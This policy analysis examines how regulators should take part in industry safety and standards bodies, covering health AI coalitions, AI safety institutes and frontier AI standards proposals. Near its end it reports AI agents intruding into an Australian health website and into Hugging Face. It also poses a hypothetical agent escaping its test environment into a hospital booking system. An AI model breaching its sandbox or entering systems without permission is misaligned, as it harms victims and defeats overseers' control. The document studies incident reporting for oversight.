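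The illustration with 100 faults shows why Groom's argument is attractive and where it could go wrong. When protected from penalties, companies voluntarily report 60 faults. If inspections are halved and inspectors find five of the 100 faults instead of ten, the number fixed falls only from 64 to 62, so the cut seems to matter little. But companies may report faults partly because they expect an inspector to find them anyway. If they reported only 40 after the cut, the number fixed would fall to 43. An agency that looks only at what its inspectors find will miss this effect until companies start reporting fewer faults.

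### Silence as a defence

Suppose the engineer says nothing about the sticking switch, and a year later her agency fines the heater maker. The company replies that a federal official heard about the fault in March and did not object.

In the United States, a company would rarely defeat an enforcement case by showing that the regulator's engineer attended a meeting and said nothing. Courts are very reluctant to hold the government to what one of its employees said. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a retired Navy worker who had lost six months of disability benefits because a Navy employee gave him out-of-date information about the earnings limit. The case concerned payments from public funds, so it doesn't settle every dispute over a fine, but a company would struggle to win by relying on an engineer's silence, which is usually a weaker argument than relying on advice.

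The company would have a stronger argument if the rule were unclear. In 1995 a federal appeals court threw out a $25,000 fine against General Electric because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given fair notice that General Electric's way of handling a contaminated solvent was illegal. If the heater rules didn't mention dust, and the agency's engineer had watched the group discuss dust without objecting, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect a penalty. A judge or the agency might also reduce a fine because of the engineer's silence.

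An agency can weaken these arguments in advance by stating in writing that its staff's comments or silence in a meeting do not approve a product or waive a penalty. The aviation guidance and the nuclear agreement both preserve the regulator's legal authority. Preserving that authority protects a later enforcement case, but it doesn't protect the agency's reputation or justify leaving a dangerous heater in use.

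### Finding the same facts independently

Part 193 protects information that a company gives the FAA from disclosure, but if the FAA obtains the same information by another means, that copy isn't protected, according to the eCFR. Rules that restrict how a regulator can use reported information need a similar limit. Otherwise, a company could prevent a fact from being used against it by reporting it first.

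The agency could buy 20 heaters, blow dust into the switches and tip the heaters over. The results would be its own evidence. But the company could fairly object that nobody would have thought of dust if the designer hadn't mentioned it.

It is difficult to decide when the agency may treat a remark made at a meeting as a lead. If it always may, protection from penalty is worth little, because the designer can see that his remark will lead to a test and then a fine. If it never may, a company could protect itself by mentioning every fault it knows about at the next meeting. The aviation programme lets investigators follow a lead from a report only when the committee has excluded the report. This keeps honest mistakes protected and means a reckless operator gains little by confessing.

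A standards group could adopt the same rule, but someone would have to decide which faults were reckless. The agency should also keep a dated record of complaints and tests so that it can later prove what it knew before the meeting. Such a record would not help with a near miss that left no evidence, and the agency may then have to choose between accepting a protected report and getting none.

### Firewalls in a small agency

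A firewall separates the staff and records involved in cooperation from those involved in enforcement, so a company can speak to one official without speaking to the people who might fine it. The NRC gained a separate enforcement office after Three Mile Island, according to Nilsen, and its officials don't normally observe INPO evaluations in their own region, so the official who watches plant managers discuss their weaknesses usually isn't the one who inspects their plants.

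The NRC's separation is less complete at the plants. The resident inspector can't keep an INPO report, but he has to read it and then keep inspecting the same plant. If INPO found the pumps badly maintained, he can't forget that, and it would be odd to want him to. The rule therefore restricts his handling of the report much more than it restricts how he uses the findings in later inspections.

The aviation programme hardly tries to assign safety reports and enforcement to different people. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA inspector on the committee also takes over any enforcement investigation. This makes the promise to employees more reliable, because no other official can quietly pursue the case. It also gives the inspector a lot of discretion, although the company and union members can see how the inspector uses it.

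As part of its current restructuring, the NRC announced in February 2026 that it would combine licensing and inspection teams for each type of facility, aiming to finish by the end of September, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Licensing isn't the same as cooperation with an industry body, and coordination has advantages. But an inspector who shares a manager and a deadline with the team that wants to license a reactor may find it harder to raise an awkward problem.

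A small agency may have too few experts to maintain a firewall. Suppose only two people in the engineer's agency understand heater switches, and one is on leave. A recall lawyer who receives a complaint about a fire needs to know whether dust could have caused it. The only available expert is the engineer, who has heard the answer in confidence. She would breach the firewall by helping, but without her the agency can't assess the complaint unless it borrows an expert from a university or another agency. That takes time, and the newcomer may know less than the company's designers.

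A firewall also needs an exception for serious danger, or it will keep warnings from the people who could act on them. The exception will discourage some companies from speaking, so it should be narrow, and companies should know about it beforehand. A small agency should tell the group at its first meeting that its engineer will notify the recall staff of any fault that could start a fire, whoever mentions it.

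## Federal officials in health AI and AI safety consortia

A regulator that can't separate cooperation from its other duties can give up its seat. In July 2024, two US health officials gave up the nonvoting seats they had held for four months on the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that develops standards for using AI in medicine. The argument over their role continued for more than a year after they left.

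### Two seats and a plan for laboratories

CHAI began in 2021 and relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024, when it named seven voting directors (CHAI, 2024). Four came from Mayo Clinic, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, and the others from Microsoft, a venture capital firm and the Digital Medicine Society. Two officials joined them as nonvoting "federal liaisons". Troy Tazbaz directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence at the FDA, which regulates medical devices, including some medical AI. Micky Tripathi led ONC, the health-IT office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that sets the requirements for certifying health software.

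The announcement gave the officials' titles but not their duties. The FDA later said its work with CHAI was based on CHAI's role in developing standards, best practices and quality management frameworks, according to Fierce Healthcare. The officials' title was also unsettled. When the two men left, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, called them "federal observers," and an observer usually has fewer rights than a nonvoting member.

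CHAI's main project was a national network of laboratories that would check medical AI before hospitals used it and monitor it afterwards. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) had proposed the network in a medical journal. Its nine authors included Tazbaz, Tripathi, Anderson and four others who became voting directors of CHAI. Tazbaz and Tripathi had therefore publicly backed CHAI's central idea before they took their seats.

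CHAI maintained that the laboratories "are not part of any government regulatory process". The FDA's leaders were less clear about this separation. At CHAI's launch event, Commissioner Robert Califf said the issue was "too large to be contained within the FDA" and that the agency would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI.

### Why the officials left

Tripathi said he was leaving because he had become the chief AI officer of HHS and co-chair of its AI task force. He now worked across all the department's agencies, which he told Fierce Healthcare "could present conflicts". The FDA said only that there was "no longer a need to engage at that level". CHAI told members in its *Predictive AI Newsletter* (2024) that both men had resigned to avoid potential conflicts of interest with the department's AI work, although the FDA had not given that reason.

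Political pressure may have contributed to the exits. In a letter of 18 June, less than three weeks before the exits became public, Republican lawmakers had criticised the FDA's involvement. But neither Tripathi nor the FDA cited the letter, and in late June the FDA was still defending such partnerships as regular practice.

Michael Pencina, one of CHAI's directors, said both officials had the appropriate federal approval to serve. That approval may have satisfied the rules on outside boards, but approval doesn't remove a conflict of interest. HHS was working out how to check the quality of medical AI, and CHAI hoped its laboratories would do much of that work.

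Leaving the board also changed less than it seemed to. According to CHAI, ONC staff stayed in its working groups and the FDA kept giving feedback. The officials had given up their most visible role, but their agencies could still influence standards while they were being drafted, when a vote matters least. Members of one working group discussed opening their meetings to the public but settled on summaries that don't identify speakers, so outsiders could not tell from them what federal staff had contributed.

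### What the critics objected to

At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that Mayo Clinic, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, had more than 200 AI deployments of its own. Fox's *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps* reports that she saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture".

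Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, replied that his staff dealt with CHAI as a liaison, as they did with other AI coalitions, and did not involve it in reviewing applications. "They don't work for us, and we don't work for them," he said. But he also told the committee that the FDA would never have the resources to review every AI product and needed a third-party certification model, which would require help from Congress. A company listening could reasonably have concluded that CHAI's laboratories might one day decide whether it could sell its software.

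In their June letter, the lawmakers alleged a "clear conflict of interest" in how standards for medical AI would be set (Aguilar, 2024, *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group*). They also warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to a body that didn't guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. In December, four House Republicans, including Miller-Meeks, wrote to Tripathi to question his office's legal authority and object to laboratories that would charge fees and be made up of competing companies (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*).

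Investors in smaller companies made a similar case. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that big corporations could use safety as a pretext to seize the market and that extra reviews of startups' intellectual property were slowing innovation. Her firm has an obvious interest, but the worry is reasonable, because under CHAI's plan a startup might have had to submit its software for reading heart scans to a laboratory at a hospital developing a rival product. John Halamka, CHAI's chairman and the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, said in March 2024 that Mayo already had a laboratory that tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own.

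CHAI replied that membership was voluntary and that startups joined to get to know their customers. By October 2025 about 700 of its 3,000 members were startups, and no company could have more than one seat in a working group. Anderson also said that CHAI's model card, a short public description of an AI product, did not require companies to reveal their intellectual property. Pencina had earlier pointed out that large technology companies held only one of the board's seven votes.

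Pencina's count was correct, but it left out the large health systems, which held four of the seven votes and can also compete with startups. Google had no director, but its employees co-chaired two of CHAI's advisory boards, including the one for patients and communities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors.

### Vote, endorsement and market power

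The federal officials had no vote, so none of these objections concerned one. If anything, giving them votes would have slightly eased the worry about market power. Assuming the board decided by simple majority, the four health systems could outvote the other three directors, but they would have needed a fifth vote if the two officials had also been voting members.

The market-power objection was mainly about who would run the laboratories. A startup would be reluctant to show its product to a competitor whether or not officials attended CHAI meetings, but it might have little choice if enough hospitals refused to buy untested software.

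The complaint about outsourcing was about endorsement. With FDA and HHS officials on CHAI's board, a company might assume that CHAI's approval would carry weight with their agencies. A disclaimer might have helped a little, but denying the officials a vote would not have, because few companies would ask whether they could vote.

The conflict-of-interest objection most directly concerned the officials' duties. Tripathi was helping to shape federal policy on a service that CHAI wanted to organise, so he would have had the same conflict with or without a vote.

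### The health department turns against CHAI

The plan for the laboratories failed before the government rejected it. Anderson had told reporters that two would be running by the end of 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, he later said the idea had collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term. One well-funded hospital had told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. CHAI concluded that hospitals mostly wanted help monitoring AI they already used, but it did not announce the change of plan until June 2025.

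That October, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing" in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They complained that CHAI had Biden appointees on its board while HHS was planning third-party audits of medical AI. They wrote that the department would not let any nonprofit or company act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Anderson told members that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role".

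O'Neill and Makary also claimed that HHS had given CHAI the power to regulate startups. This was wrong, and O'Neill himself told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. O'Neill said he wanted to correct the perception that it was a regulator. That complaint is fairer, because Biden officials had encouraged the perception even after Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network of laboratories, but Anderson said he didn't know what she meant.

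In January 2025 HHS published an AI plan that cited the paper Tazbaz and Tripathi had written with CHAI's leaders. The plan suggested that the department might consider rules to support a public-private network for checking medical AI. Neither the network nor the rules followed, so the episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a change in policy. But the idea did move from a joint paper into a federal plan without either official casting a vote.

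CHAI's closeness to one administration hurt it when the next one took over. Microsoft and Amazon left after the attacks, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer resigned from the board. Anderson said that no hospitals or other care providers had left.

In December 2025 O'Neill said companies could talk to the department directly and that "you don't pay dues to anyone", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*. CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* reports that some were already doing so in a private chat room, which the federal Medicare agency opened in August 2025. The chat room grew to 1,700 members, only a handful of whom were patient advocates, doctors or hospital representatives.

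In February 2026 officials used the chat room to invite companies to an FDA session on health chatbots. Representatives of at least 35 industry organisations came, but the meeting did not appear on the FDA's public calendar. The chat room's code of conduct says the group is not an advisory committee. Joseph Daval, a former FDA lawyer, thought it resembled one. A formal committee would have to meet requirements for independence and balance. The department had removed the intermediary but was still close to the industry, and the public could see less of their relationship than when two named officials sat on CHAI's board.

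HHS also issued a public request for information on medical AI on 23 December 2025, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), and received more than 7,300 comments. Commenters' main requests included better benchmarks and evaluation metrics, according to TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*. CHAI's laboratories were meant to meet a similar need. A draft Senate bill would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under ONC, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

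CHAI has meanwhile turned its attention to the states, some of which are setting up sandboxes, or supervised trials, for medical AI. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Anderson considers the lack of proof that these tools work a bigger obstacle than policy.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, reversed CHAI's arrangement by convening the companies itself. In February 2024 it launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, universities and civil society groups. NIST writes voluntary guidance and can't fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

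Organisations applied to join by describing the expertise, data or tools they could contribute, and those that NIST accepted signed a cooperative research agreement. Members worked in five groups covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and safety and security. NIST decided what guidance to publish under its own name, so it did not need a vote, and the consortium was clearly not a private body using the government's authority.

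A government host can also change the purpose of the work. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreement with members, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". That June the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main contact in government for testing AI.

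### The case for a separate technical institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute said at its launch in 2023 that it was not a regulator. The case for this separation is that companies such as the heater maker might be more open about faults with a government laboratory that cannot punish them. The laboratory could study the faults and publish better tests, and a regulator could use those tests without learning which company had revealed each fault.

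In aviation, NASA has collected pilots' confidential safety reports for the FAA since 1976, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

There is some evidence that AI companies will cooperate on these terms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. They might have signed a similar agreement with a regulator, but probably with more conditions. NIST's position also gave it some freedom in health AI. When HHS was attacking CHAI in October 2025, CHAI had recently announced a collaboration with NIST, according to Gizmodo.

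But separation protects a regulator only if the advice it receives is sound, and an institute without legal powers may find it hard to stay independent because it relies on companies for access to unreleased models. If it publishes a harsh assessment, a company could delay access to its next model or share less about it. Even without hiding anything, the institute might respond to this pressure by choosing a test that companies find easier to accept or postponing a difficult question.

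The advice can then gain legal force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI and discovers its violation through an internal review. If companies had persuaded NIST to weaken that guidance, they would also have weakened enforcement in Texas, even though NIST is not an enforcement agency and the companies had never met the Texas attorney general.

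The HHS plan is a milder example of the same process, since it relied on a paper that officials wrote with the people who hoped to run the laboratories. A regulator can guard against this by employing a few experts to repeat an institute's tests and question its choices. The regulator should also know which companies helped write the advice and which objections the institute rejected.

The argument also assumes that another agency is responsible for enforcement. In medicine that is often the FDA, which can refuse to let a company sell an unsafe device. When NIST launched its consortium, the institute could have warned a company and other parts of government about a dangerous fault in a general-purpose AI model, but no US federal agency had a general power to keep such a model off the market.

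## A regulator's seat in a frontier AI standards body

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary used export controls to restrict two frontier AI models (those among the most capable general-purpose models at the time), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got round a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. According to the South African news site TechCentral, it restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules to follow. The episode gave AI companies a strong reason to want a more predictable arrangement, and several of their proposals involve a standards body.

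### The proposals in December 2026

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan on 14 July. He proposed an industry-funded body, modelled on FINRA and backed by the US government, that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US.

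Hassabis would put government representatives on the board with the companies, whereas the SEC supervises FINRA from outside. TechCentral doesn't specify whether the representatives would vote.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within about a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Under his plan, companies could advise the agency, but only the agency would decide.

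The White House considered a body of this kind. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that a draft executive order then stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

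The three companies now plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without government oversight. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. 李 adds that the working group hadn't decided whether the Authority would run tests itself or who could join. The group had discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, but nobody had yet approached some of the people on its list.

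As of early December, the Authority appears to be only a plan. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the work on a standards body, but the Authority's name and timetable come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her publication had not independently verified the report.

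The White House accord is further along. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page, signed on 29 September, in which six companies voluntarily promised internal safety controls, a team to check them and an outside auditor. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls.
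- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them. But each company picks its own auditor, and the accord doesn't make any agency responsible for acting on the auditor's findings.

Other initiatives are even looser. Under the Paris call for AI safety and security, ten AI companies have agreed to some independent testing and to give early warnings. When BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed the call, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Executives from several AI companies attended the launch of a set of principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against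 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that these principles aren't designed to shape future regulation. It also reports that Hassabis, their best-known industry backer, stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair.

An agency that only wants to help write a standard doesn't have to wait for any of this. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited government, industry and others to join a consensus-based project on managing frontier AI risks.

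### Who could punish a company

A seat for a regulator is only worth arguing about if the regulator has some power. Several public bodies could act against a frontier AI company, while the testing institutes mostly could not:

| Public body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model | Covers models on the EU market |
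| California's attorney general | Seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's frontier AI law | The law largely holds companies to safety plans they write themselves |
| New York's attorney general | Seek penalties under a similar state law | The law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually can't fine a company for a first deception |
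| US Commerce Department | Restrict exports of a model | The rules were built for physical goods |
| Australia's proposed regulator | Enforce mandatory safety standards, with penalties | Parliament hasn't yet passed the law |
| US and UK testing institutes | Test models that companies agree to share | Can't order a company to change or withdraw a model |

The Commission has the clearest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US has no comparable general federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government intent on removing rules it considers burdensome, while the states keep passing their own. State enforcers therefore face the possibility that the federal government will try to displace their laws.

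The FTC could enforce some voluntary promises. If a company falsely told the public that it had hired an outside auditor under the accord, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to matter to customers. A company that promised little, or worded its promise as an aim, would be much harder to pursue.

Under the plan Australia announced on 10 November, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not yet defined a frontier company, set the penalties or given a start date.

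The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI but no legal power to compel tests, according to the unofficial AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, also relies on companies' cooperation.

Compulsory tests alone would not make an institute a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. Under the framework, CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed institute would therefore do little to restrain companies.

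CAISI is also less separate from enforcement than it looks, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June. A company might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would share a bad test result with the rest of the department.

### How frontier AI differs from aviation and nuclear power

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power for AI, and turn them into five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources.

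That conclusion is reasonable, but they chose two industries where consortia had been key to improving safety. Two successes show that such bodies sometimes work, but not how often. In the chemical industry's programme, members improved more slowly than other firms. Airlines and nuclear plants also had a regulator with legal powers throughout. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group whose founders include the three companies behind the Authority, also draws on aviation and nuclear power for lessons on sharing information. Frontier AI differs from both industries in at least four ways that affect a regulator's seat.

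The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If five companies voted under ASTM's 90 percent rule, any one of them could block a standard, because four yes votes out of five is only 80 percent. On a committee with 40 votes, blocking a standard takes five opponents. A regulator without a vote would therefore need to persuade only one company to block a weak standard, but all five to pass a strict one.

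Independent board members can limit the companies' influence only if the voting rule lets them outvote the companies. Suppose Hassabis's board had 11 members: six independent experts, three from companies, one from government and one from the open-source community. If a standard needed a simple majority, the six experts could adopt it against everyone else's votes. If it needed 90 percent, any two members could block it, so the companies would keep their veto. Both results would be the same if the government member had no vote.

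A small industry also makes anonymity difficult. The FAA can publish a summary of an incident without naming the airline, but if only five companies could have built a model, readers will often guess which one did. A small industry is easier for an agency to follow, however. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the law can deal with a handful of firms without a massive expansion of the state. But the number of firms may grow, and newcomers can be hard to recruit. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO, even though it has had more than four decades to prove its worth.

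An ASTM ballot stays open at least 30 days, and a standard may need several ballots. A heater changes little in that time, but an AI company may have replaced the model the standard was written for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes testing before release as a moving target for this reason, and adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Nguyen and colleagues would have a standards body certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single model's score. Such a standard would go out of date more slowly, but a company could more easily follow a good process on paper and still release a dangerous model.

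Because the body revises its standards quickly, an official who attends four times a year could miss an entire revision. A regulator would probably need to assign someone to the work nearly full time, which raises the risk that the official grows close to the companies.

Some of the body's findings could be dangerous to publish. A report on exactly how a model helped testers break into a power company's network could help a criminal, unlike a report that a heater's switch sticks in dust. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. They also expect a body with early access to every frontier model to become a major target for spies. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details.

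The restrictions could shut some regulators out of the most important discussions. The Commission and the Australian regulator might be able to fine the company, but the US is unlikely to let their officials see classified results. And where minutes can't be published in full, outsiders lose one way to check whether the officials who attend have become too friendly with the industry.

**Competition law.** The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to a September 2026 AFP report in The Straits Times. Cohere competes with those developers, but the concern has a legal basis. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that makers of steel electrical conduit could be liable under antitrust law for packing a standards meeting with new members who voted down plastic conduit. If three AI companies wrote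 a test that open-source developers couldn't pass, they might face a similar claim. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier than a shared safety test, because it looks more like an agreement to restrict output.

A nonvoting official would give the companies little protection from antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina dental board run by practising dentists was not immune from that law, because the state didn't actively supervise it. A supervisor had to review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. The case was about state boards, so it is only a guide, but on this reasoning an official could help protect the companies only if the body's decisions required the official's agreement.

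### Four designs

The plan for the Authority, as reported, has no public seat. It could start work without waiting for Congress. Without a US official present, foreign developers might join more readily, and nobody could mistake an official's attendance for government approval. The Authority could also be a sensible first step if the companies can agree on incident reporting faster than legislators can.

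The body's main weakness is that companies can ignore it or never join. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Voluntary membership has worked for INPO, but the NRC still regulates plants that ignore INPO.

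Giving **a seat only to a testing institute** would bring in public experts who can't fine anyone. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes are well placed for this because they have technical expertise and an international mandate, and can bring people together. A company might show CAISI a worrying test result that it would hide from the FTC. The institute could also repeat the company's tests and tell the other members if it couldn't reproduce the results.

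But an institute can see only what companies choose to show it. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant access release by release, under non-disclosure agreements. They propose that companies commit to funding and model access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. Even with guaranteed access, the institute would have to pass a serious finding to someone with the power to act on it, and in the US it isn't obvious who that would be.

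**A nonvoting seat for an enforcer** means that the person who hears of a danger works for an agency that can act on it. She can also warn companies that a proposed standard falls short of the law before they build their systems around it.

Cooperation and enforcement conflict most directly in this design, and frontier AI adds the problem of choosing which enforcer gets the seat. If the FTC had it, the European Commission would hear nothing, though its powers are greater. A company could also tell the public that "the regulator" had been present. If all the enforcers had seats, officials could outnumber companies, and the companies would probably hold their frank discussions elsewhere.

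**A supervising agency that approves the body's rules** has concurrence power, so it doesn't need a seat. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies' expertise should inform the standards, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight must not write the rules that bind them. It would make the standards mandatory and leave the final decision to government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) adds a rule that standards can never fall below a level already set. It also proposes giving the government emergency powers subject to prompt court review, which might have made the June shutdown less chaotic.

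Of the four designs, this one is best for enforcement, but it requires a law and an agency with enough experts to judge the rules it approves. If the agency took as long to review each rule as the SEC is allowed to take with FINRA's, it could fall behind advances in AI models. It could avoid this by letting urgent changes take effect immediately and suspending the bad ones later, as the SEC can for some FINRA rules.

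A supervising agency could also serve the government of the day instead of the public. An administration might use its approval power against a company it disliked. TechCentral notes that the Hassabis plan would leave the export-control powers in place. Independent board members and court review would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### One incident in all four

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own, infiltrated an Australian government health website that included the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman. A review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations. One was to consider requiring companies to report, within a fixed time, misbehaving AI and cyber incidents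 involving agents.

The company responsible for such an incident may not be the first to notice it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably done it. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have started too late to warn Hugging Face.

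Suppose a company does notice first. On Monday it finds that an agent it was testing has left the test environment and entered a hospital's booking system. It shuts the agent down and tells the standards body on Tuesday, but it hasn't told the hospital. The company wants to understand what happened before it tells anyone else, but the hospital would want to know immediately, because the agent may have copied patients' records or left a way back in.

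| Design | Who in government knows on Tuesday | Who can make the company warn the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No public seat | Nobody | Nobody, until an enforcer finds out |
| Testing institute only | The institute | Nobody, unless the institute passes it on |
| Nonvoting enforcer | That enforcer | The enforcer, if its powers cover the case |
| Supervising agency | The agency, if its rules require a report | The agency |

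Without a public seat, the body can still warn the other companies about the hole in the test environment, which is worth doing because they may use similar software. But the hospital depends on the company's goodwill or on pressure from its competitors, who might not want the public to hear about another runaway agent.

An institute could examine the agent on Tuesday afternoon and tell the company how it got out. If the institute then told the hospital without the company's consent, it might lose access to the next model. The institute should agree with the companies beforehand that it will warn the victims of any intrusion, because it will be in a weak position to negotiate afterward.

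An enforcer in the room can order the company to preserve its records and warn the hospital, but only if she has the legal power, which isn't certain. California's law requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. The EU's rules might not cover a model that was still in testing. If the hospital were in Australia, a US official might have no clear duty to it. The company might also have waited until Friday to tell the body, knowing she would be there.

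A supervising agency could approve a rule that companies must report any unauthorised entry to the agency and the victim within a day, which would make it much less important whom they told first. Companies could still argue that an AI agent's visit wasn't an "entry", or fail to notice it, so the agency would also need to inspect their records. Companies might report more fully if the agency limited how it could use their reports against them.

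In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding use protections for frontier companies that voluntarily disclose unauthorised activity, and the review separately recommended exploring similar protections for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the review's recommendations, but its November announcement didn't mention use protection. The case for use protection is weaker once the law requires a report, because the company must then report with or without protection. It is stronger for a near miss, such as an agent that tried to leave the test environment and failed, which the law might not cover and outsiders would never discover.

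### Charter terms for a nonvoting seat

An enforcer might still accept a nonvoting seat, perhaps because no legislature will create a supervising agency soon. The charter, the document that sets out the body's rules, should then include terms like these:

1. **No implied endorsement.** The agency's attendance, comments and silence do not approve any standard, model or conduct, and no member may present them as approval.
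2. **Duty to act on serious danger.** The agency's representative must report any serious danger to its enforcement staff within 24 hours, whoever mentioned it. The agency may act on it immediately and may warn anyone at risk.
3. **Limited use protection.** The agency will not base a penalty on information that a company volunteers before the agency has learned it elsewhere. This does not cover deliberate or reckless violations, false statements, or information that the law already requires the company to report. It never prevents an order to fix a problem.
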